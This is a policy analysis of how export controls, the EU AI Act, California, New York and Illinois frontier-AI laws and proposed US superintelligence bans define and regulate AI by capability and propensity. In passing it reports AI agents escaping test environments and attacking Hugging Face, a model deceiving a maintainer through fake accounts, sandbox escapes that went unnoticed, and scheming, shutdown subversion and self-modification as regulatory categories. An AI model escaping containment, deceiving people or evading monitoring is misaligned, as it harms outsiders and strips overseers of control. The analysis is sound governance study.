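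Nobody found out how well the control would work. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights from the list and restricted access to computing power instead.

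### Intrusion software

The best evidence of false positives comes from an earlier attempt to control hacking tools. In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools related to *intrusion software*. They were responding to companies such as Hacking Team, an Italian firm that sold spyware to repressive governments.

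The text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software also had to either extract or modify data, or change a program's normal operation so that it would run instructions from outside. The controls covered systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

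This distinction was supposed to protect security research, but researchers use much the same techniques as attackers. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an exploit and explains to the software's maker how it works. If the maker is in another country, that explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. A company could need a licence to discuss an ongoing attack with its own foreign staff.

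Objections increased sharply in May 2015, when BIS proposed a version that would require licences for exports to every country except Canada. Google, which opposed the rule, warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. There was also evidence of actual harm. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because moving research between countries was legally difficult. BIS abandoned its proposal and the United States asked the other members to change the text.

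The controls also produced false negatives. Italy had adopted them, yet in 2015 its government gave Hacking Team a licence to export to many countries, then revoked it the following year. The definition correctly covered the company's product, but that had little effect while officials were willing to approve the sales.

In December 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged for responding to cyberattacks or for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it. These exemptions depend on what people are doing with the technology, because defenders and attackers can use technology with the same function. The members also excluded some software that only provides updates.

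The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports allows most sales to most countries without a licence. An exporter can't use the exception if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. Stricter conditions apply to government buyers in many countries. The American version therefore uses a technical description to identify controlled items, then exempts harmless sales based on the buyer's identity and purpose.

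In November 2021, BIS also added the Israeli company NSO Group to the Entity List, saying that the company had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists, among others. BIS based the listing on how earlier buyers had used the spyware, so it did not need to show that the software exceeded a technical limit.

### Conduct of the buyer and of the AI system

An end-user rule is a kind of propensity rule for people and organisations. BIS restricts a buyer because of how it expects the buyer to behave, judging by the buyer's past conduct, owners or headquarters country. The headquarters country is easy to check but is weak evidence of how an individual company will behave. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory can face the same chip restrictions, although BIS can distinguish between them when it reviews a licence application.

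None of the export controls described here depends on how an AI system tends to behave. Chips have no such tendencies, and although models do, the control on model weights depended on training compute and whether the weights were published. The full title of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill pending in the Senate, refers to the item as "Weaponizable Advanced Technology" and the buyers as "Covered High-Risk Actors". The House bill of the same name would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips.

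These controls were written mainly to keep capabilities away from particular buyers. A government that fears a foreign army has little reason to relax them because a model behaves well, since the army could retrain the model after receiving its weights. Some kinds of good behaviour could make the export more dangerous, because a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a hostile user than one that ignores them. Evidence about a model's propensities would matter more to an export authority worried about loss of control abroad.

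## Which basis do the laws already passed use?

Export controls limit who can obtain chips and models abroad. The European Union and three American states have also passed laws on how developers must manage the risks of their most advanced models. Coverage under all four laws depends mostly on the size of the model or its developer. The laws require developers to assess dangerous capabilities, and they address propensity through risk assessments and incident reports.

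### How the EU identifies models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

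The legal test is therefore mainly about capability, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP is only presumptive evidence of it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but prefers it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

A common estimate for language models is:

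*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that V3 performed about as well as leading closed models.

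The presumption would not apply to a model like V3, but the Act could still cover it. The Commission could show from benchmarks that the model had high-impact capabilities, or designate it using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users, but not a tendency to misbehave.

### How a provider can rebut the presumption

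A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their use of chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The duty to notify can therefore begin before there is a model to test.

When the provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and the Commission advises it to add details such as the model's architecture and training data. The provider has to produce the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

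The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, but the provider can count them later when it has to show that it is reducing the risk. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could therefore help a provider meet its duties but not avoid them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google treat misuse in much the same way in their own frameworks.

Because the test compares each model with the best ones available, it could leave out dangerous models. The Commission expects the threshold for "high-impact" to rise as models improve, so a provider could argue that a new model no longer qualifies if it is only as capable as the best model of two years earlier. But if that earlier model could help someone make a weapon, so can the new one. A relative test keeps the number of covered models manageable, but the danger depends on what a model can do and how well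 society has prepared for it.

### Capabilities and propensities in the Code of Practice

A provider can show that it complies with the Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code's safety chapter requires providers to assess four risks, which the Georgetown University research centre CSET lists as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers must also look for other systemic risks.

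The table places some related items from the chapter's lists of capabilities and propensities side by side.

| The model is able to | The model tends to |
|---|---|
| Manipulate, persuade or deceive people | Use its capabilities in harmful ways, such as deceiving people |
| Evade human oversight | Resist changes to its goals, or seek power |
| Carry out cyberattacks | Act without reasonable regard for legal duties ("lawlessness") |
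| Operate autonomously and use tools | Collude with other AI systems |

The two lists do not have equal weight. For each of the four required risks, a provider must define *risk tiers*, the levels it uses to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider may also use propensities or estimates of risk to define the tiers.

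OpenAI's capability tiers for cyberattacks fit this requirement. A limit on dishonesty like the one xAI adopted in 2025 would not be enough by itself, because it does not describe what a model can do. The Code's preference is understandable because rare misconduct is hard to measure, but a provider can comply with tiers that place a model prone to misconduct at the same level as one that is not.

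Propensity matters more after the provider has set its tiers. Providers must evaluate models with up-to-date methods, and these evaluations can cover capabilities, propensities, affordances and actual effects. They must also leave a safety margin, for example to allow for capabilities that testers may have missed. Under the Code, a provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is close to a conditional ban, except that the provider writes the criteria and makes the first judgement.

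### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (2026) reports that the new enforcement team has 38 people.

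The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

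OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. By November, the Commission was also asking about reports that new models are harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

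*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October thought this exemption meant that the Act did not cover testing. OpenAI never intended to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so it fits the exemption well.

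For models that a developer does sell, the Commission's guidelines treat everything from the start of the main training run as one life cycle, and the provider must assess risks throughout it. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But if the lawyers are right, a model that nobody planned to sell could fall outside the rules even if it exceeded the compute threshold, had dangerous skills and attacked strangers.

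### The argument over SB 1047

American states passed their present laws after a dispute over a stricter bill. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Silicon Valley mobilised against the bill, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

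In his veto message, Newsom argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, adding that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

The drug-discovery model that proposed the nerve agent VX is one piece of evidence for his concern about small models. No threshold near 10^26 operations would cover a model like that.

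Supporters replied that the size test was meant to spare small developers. A start-up that could not spend $100 million on one training run would not have to pay for lawyers, safety plans and audits. Supporters also expected the largest models to be the first to reach new dangerous abilities. This is a good argument for exempting most small models, but it does not show that the exempt models are safe.

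Lawmakers can partly combine the two positions by setting lower thresholds for dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU and state laws on advanced models have no such lower threshold and cover only models with general abilities, so a specialised biology model of any size could fall outside them.

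A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. Size was still no better a guide to danger, but SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so covering the wrong models does much less harm than it would have under SB 1047.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do the main duties under Illinois's SB 315. New York's law originally used both 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but amendments replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

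| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a covered model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue that triggers the fuller duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
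| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Developers below the revenue limit still have some duties to publish information and report incidents. Those above it must also publish and follow a safety framework. A revenue test protects young companies from this extra duty, but it can also exempt a company that has plenty of money and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which was founded to build superintelligent AI, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product.

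The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
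- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York adopted the same definition when it amended its law. Illinois also modeled its law on California's (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

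The definition does not depend on what the developer intended. A model can help with a weapon only if it has the skill and is willing to comply, while autonomous crime and evading control also depend on what the model does on its own initiative. California's requirements for safety frameworks cover both capability and propensity. A large developer must explain the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

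Illinois does more to check these promises. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Outside auditors must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are (Wilson Sonsini). An auditor could therefore find that a company followed all its procedures without establishing that its models were safe.

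### Reporting what a model did

Incident-reporting requirements are the part of these laws most directly based on propensity. One of California's four types of critical safety incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's amended law has the same category, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

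The exception for tests is sensible, because developers would otherwise have a reason not to test for deception. This category applies even if nobody is hurt, so it can give a warning before a disaster. California's other types of incident require actual harm. For example, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

These definitions are narrow enough that the worst known incidents of 2026 may not qualify. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, but they injured nobody. They also wrote openly about what they were doing, so OpenAI could argue that the agents had not deceived it. In the UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to deceive the maintainer of a software project rather than the model's own developer.

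New York's earlier text was broader. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*). That wording would probably have covered both incidents. It could also have produced many reports of minor misbehaviour if officials had read the link to critical harm loosely.

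European law starts from harm, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. It gives providers five days to report these breaches.

A duty to report conduct works only if someone notices the conduct. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI missed months of warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. A developer that monitors its models poorly may have nothing to report, so regulators cannot treat few reports as evidence that a company's models behave well.

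### How little the laws forbid

Officials can check compute and revenue fairly easily, but these laws leave most of the harder work of measuring capability and propensity to developers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the EU's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, even about compute. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. The Commission's power to test models itself would help if 38 people can use it often enough.

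Size thresholds also cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will rise from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Commission can itself change the EU threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member states. In California, an agency can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for this.

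So far, covering a harmless model by mistake has had modest consequences. Under the state laws, its developer has to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, pay for an audit, but can still release the model. If a developer's framework promises to withhold dangerous models, California law requires the developer to keep that promise, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

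Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to go further and bar developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but amendments removed it before the law took effect.

The EU has the strongest powers of the four because the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model if tests raise serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Its maximum fines are also much larger. A company with annual turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

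## What would the proposed bans on superintelligent AI prohibit?

Current laws mostly let developers release very capable models if they assess and manage the risks. Some recent bills would ban certain models because their sponsors fear *superintelligence*, which usually means AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work. The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). But Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Axios, 2026), and later bills may copy the bill's wording.

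### How the bill defines superintelligence

Before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar issued a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with a two-part definition of superintelligence. The first part covers AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of people in a broad range of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Both parts concern capability, so a developer's good intentions and a system's good behaviour make no difference to whether the definition applies.

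The bill itself appears to set a higher bar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. Suppose a model tested in 100 fields does better than people in 40, equally well in 25 and worse in 35. It matches or exceeds people in 65 fields, which is probably "a broad range", but it beats them in fewer than half.

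The result also depends on which people the regulator compares the model with, and neither wording settles that choice. A model might beat the average adult at contract law, chemistry and chess, yet lose to a specialist in each.

The phrase "easily be modified" raises a different problem, because a change that is easy for a company may be impossible for an individual. Techniques that improve a finished model typically take less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 1 per cent is 10^24 operations, which would take a data centre with 10,000 fast chips about three days and a hobbyist with one such chip about 80 years. The phrase would also stop a developer from avoiding the ban by adding safeguards that it could switch off. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, would therefore both be legal or both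 be illegal under this part of the definition.

No one can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so applying the second part of the definition would require proxies such as hacking skill, persuasion and the ability to work alone for long periods. "Undermining" a government also takes much less than overthrowing one, and an effective disinformation campaign might qualify.

### The pause and the penalties

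The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold to impose safety duties rather than a pause. According to Stan, the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

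Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution or loss of the right to do business. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

### The precursor traits

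The bill's widest prohibition covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. According to Del Schlangen's critical November 2026 article in Reason, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The ban applies to use within a company as well as public release.

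Reason and Roll Call together identify five of the traits. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 3 September) lists it among the dangerous abilities that the bill would ban.

| Trait | Ability, tendency or purpose? | A test that could establish it | Main difficulty |
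|---|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Ability | Compare research teams' progress with and without the model | Deciding how much automation or acceleration is enough |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Ability | Have the model attack copies of real, defended systems | Deciding how well defended the targets must be |
| "Uplifting" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Ability, measured through its effect on users | Have experts grade plans that people write with and without the model | Choosing which people and which older tools to compare it with |
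| Deceiving humans | Ability, but easy to read as a tendency | For ability, ask the model to mislead volunteers; for tendency, count lies that nobody requested | Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie |
| Modifying its own functions | Ability, which depends on access | Give the model its own code and training tools in an isolated laboratory | Deciding whether "functions" includes saved notes and new tools |
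| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | Ability, but easy to read as a tendency | For ability, tell the model to resist shutdown; for tendency, shut it down during ordinary work | A model may behave differently if it suspects a test |

None of the traits concerns the developer's purpose. Roll Call describes deception and self-modification as capacities, so a model that could deceive people but never did would still seem to have the deception trait. This trait is therefore easy to prove but nearly useless for telling models apart. Testing for a tendency to deceive would distinguish them better, but testers would need many more test runs and a limit on how often a model may deceive people.

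Whether an AI system can modify itself depends heavily on what a developer connects to the model. An agent that writes notes for its later use changes how it will behave, though its weights stay the same. If that counts as self-modification, many ordinary AI office assistants can modify themselves. If only changes to the weights count, a model in a normal product would lack the necessary access, although it might succeed if someone gave it that access.

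### The objection that the bill would ban current AI

Schlangen mainly objects that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do and that, by the sponsors' own account, it would outlaw today's leading models. In the press release introducing the bill, the sponsors wrote that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions match traits listed in the bill. A court would not treat a press release as proof of what any particular model can do, but the sponsors could hardly argue that they had only future systems in mind.

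The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether doubling the pace of progress, as METR estimated for Anthropic, counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But "automate" has no such qualifier. The two words can give different answers, as a simple formula shows. If a model does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, then:

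*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

A model that does half the research ten times as fast as people speeds up the whole by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. One that does nine-tenths of it at that speed raises the pace about fivefold. Neither automates all the research, so a court that required complete automation could ban them only under the words "greatly accelerate". A court that accepted partial automation would ban both, and perhaps also a program that completes lines of code.

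Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but if a company's last three models each sped up its research, its managers could hardly say they were unaware that the next one might do so. The sponsors' public warnings would make it even harder for managers to plead ignorance.

Unless the law protects people who promptly report finding a listed trait, the ban on possession gives companies a reason to test less. A company that finds such a trait in its model already possesses a forbidden system, and the test report is evidence against the company. The sponsors plan for the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect some developers to come forward, but a developer would want legal protection in writing. Outside evaluators with copies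 of a model would need it too.

The ban on precursor traits would also outlast the pause, which would end once the department had rules. If most leading models have at least one of these traits, the department could grant few charters for models like them unless their developers first removed the traits. Moonshot only modestly reduced the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that this would be difficult. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and hopes that AI will produce medical breakthroughs, but a model good enough to speed up medical research might also be able to speed up AI research.

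### Two current models under the definitions

Published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 show which words in the bill matter most.

| Wording | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains | Arguably covered, since OpenAI's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence | Unclear: Anthropic thinks that it could not replace all of the company's researchers, but this leaves many other fields |
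| Beats people in most domains | Not established by that statement | Not established |
| Can get round restrictions to hack into computers | Covered: OpenAI gave it a Critical rating for cyberattacks | Probably covered: when UK AISI asked it to escape from a weakly protected test environment, 45% of its attempts succeeded unnoticed |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Covered if automating part of the work is enough | Covered if automating part of the work is enough; uncertain if the model must double the pace |
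| Can deceive people | Covered | Covered |
| Tends to deceive people | Depends on the limit: it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of simulated hacking runs | Depends on the limit, and on whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test |

*Artificial general intelligence* usually means AI about as capable as a person across most mental work. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify. If he is right, Astra matches human performance and might count as superintelligence under the sponsors' summary, which uses the word "match". It would not necessarily count under a definition that requires a system to beat people. A remark by a company's president is weak evidence that Astra meets either definition.

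The precursor list is less sensitive to wording, because any one trait is enough to bring a model under the ban. OpenAI's own rating of Astra's hacking skill would probably do so, whatever a court decided about research or deception. Schlangen's conclusion that the bill would outlaw current models is strong, but the hacking trait supports it better than the research trait that the article emphasises.

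A ban that relied on such ratings would also depend on the people who produce them. OpenAI reportedly dismantled its Preparedness team in August 2026, shortly after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on the decision and describes the team's job as assessing whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. A company that faced dissolution for a high rating would have even less reason to pay for such a team, so the new department would need its own testers.

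### The case for banning early

Supporters of the bill can accept that it covers current models, because they want to halt development before a system becomes too powerful to stop. A ban that applied only to superintelligence would require officials to find and shut down a system that might be able to hide its abilities, copy itself or prevent people from switching it off. If the crime depends on whether a system can disempower humanity, the first convincing evidence that it can may come too late to stop it.

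Sanders and Casar argue that companies are already losing control. In their announcement, they cite the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests and attacked Hugging Face, and complain that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also mention that people have used AI to create new viruses. Miotti (2026) argues in the opinion article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Miotti also co-wrote Bilge's article for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

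Some people who build these systems agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is notable because the bill could end their employers' main work, but they may not speak for most of their colleagues.

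The speed of progress strengthens the argument for acting early. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they advance as much during an eleven-week assessment like METR's as they used to in 22 weeks. A regulator that also needed months for hearings and appeals could rule on a model the company had replaced long before.

The sponsors also want to hold companies to their promises. In their announcement, they quote earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies would stop or delay development if safeguards proved inadequate, and say that none has taken meaningful steps to act on those statements. This is too strong for OpenAI, which had already paused some of its training, though no law required the pause and OpenAI chose its length.

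These arguments justify intervening before superintelligence exists, but they do not show that every listed trait deserves a permanent ban. A government could respond to hacking skill by requiring secure laboratories and constant monitoring, and ban only systems that come closer to escaping human control. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Supporters of a ban would answer that safeguards have already failed, and that nobody knows how far current models are from one that cannot be contained.

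Other countries could also continue development during an American pause. If a foreign developer were only a few months behind, the pause would delay superintelligence only briefly unless other countries joined it. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

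### Narrower bans and bills that measure

In November, Casar followed with a smaller proposal, a "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. He thinks it could attract some Republican support. A bill limited to this danger would not restrict a model that could hack or deceive but did not help build its successors.

Such a ban could target either what a model can do or what a company uses it for. A ban on certain uses would be easier to check, because a company's logs record which jobs its agents ran. It would also let the company sell a capable model to hospitals while forbidding it to use the same model for AI research. But an inspector would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, and a company could move the research to a contractor.

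Casar has not yet settled these questions. When an interviewer asked how the narrower ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

The definition matters because companies already use AI to develop AI. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports that two leading laboratories disclosed in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself. A ban on any AI help would outlaw their normal way of working. A ban on research with no human involvement would probably not affect it, and a company could comply by having one engineer approve each stage without understanding it. A limit on the rate of progress would be harder to evade this way, but measuring the rate requires access to unreleased models and months of work.

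The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, another proposal from 2026, would measure such progress without banning it. This approach would suit a government that thinks a ban may become necessary but does not yet know what to prohibit.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, also puts evaluation first. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and noncompliant developers would face fines of at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *S. 2938*).

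This bill takes more account of propensity. Its definition of an incident includes "scheming behavior", which usually means an AI system hiding its aims or abilities from the people in charge of it. The definition also covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. An ability to deceive would not by itself count as an incident. The better a system is at scheming, the less likely people are to detect the behavior and report it.

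The programme would also assess whether models were approaching superintelligence. LegisLetter lists three features of a model for the programme to examine: operating alone for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially changing itself to escape human control. A definition that required all three features would cover far fewer systems than one that required any one of them. For example, a highly capable medical model that could work for only an hour without help would not meet the definition requiring all three.

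The Department of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would have to consider even nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence, which MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes with approval. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. The compute threshold would be hard to update, because both houses of Congress would have to approve any new definition the Secretary of Energy proposed. More efficient training might bring dangerous models below the threshold while Congress debated.

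A third American bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, according to Common Dreams. The guidelines might help careful companies, but others could ignore them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a 2026 bill in Britain seeks to ban superintelligent AI. British courts, like American ones, would have difficulty deciding when a system had become superintelligent.

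### Forbidding the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence

A legislature could avoid testing systems by banning attempts to create superintelligence. A clause might read, "No person may train an AI system, or pay for its training, for the purpose of creating superintelligence." Such a clause could apply before a system exists, and criminal law already punishes attempts, including some that could never have succeeded.

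Proving the purpose might also be easier than usual, because a laboratory that needs billions of dollars has to tell investors what the money is for and attract researchers who want to work on the project. Safe Superintelligence, for example, put the goal in its name. If the law made it a crime to pursue that goal, openly funded superintelligence projects would probably lose most of their American investors, even if prosecutors never won a case.

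An earlier weapons ban shows when a ban based on design intent can work. In 1995, countries agreed a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. It does not cover blindness that other military lasers cause by accident. Governments could accept that gap because an accidental injury from a range-finding laser is far less serious than a weapon built to blind whole units. The gap would be much harder to accept for superintelligence, because a system that could overpower humanity would be just as dangerous if its developer had only wanted a better AI programmer.

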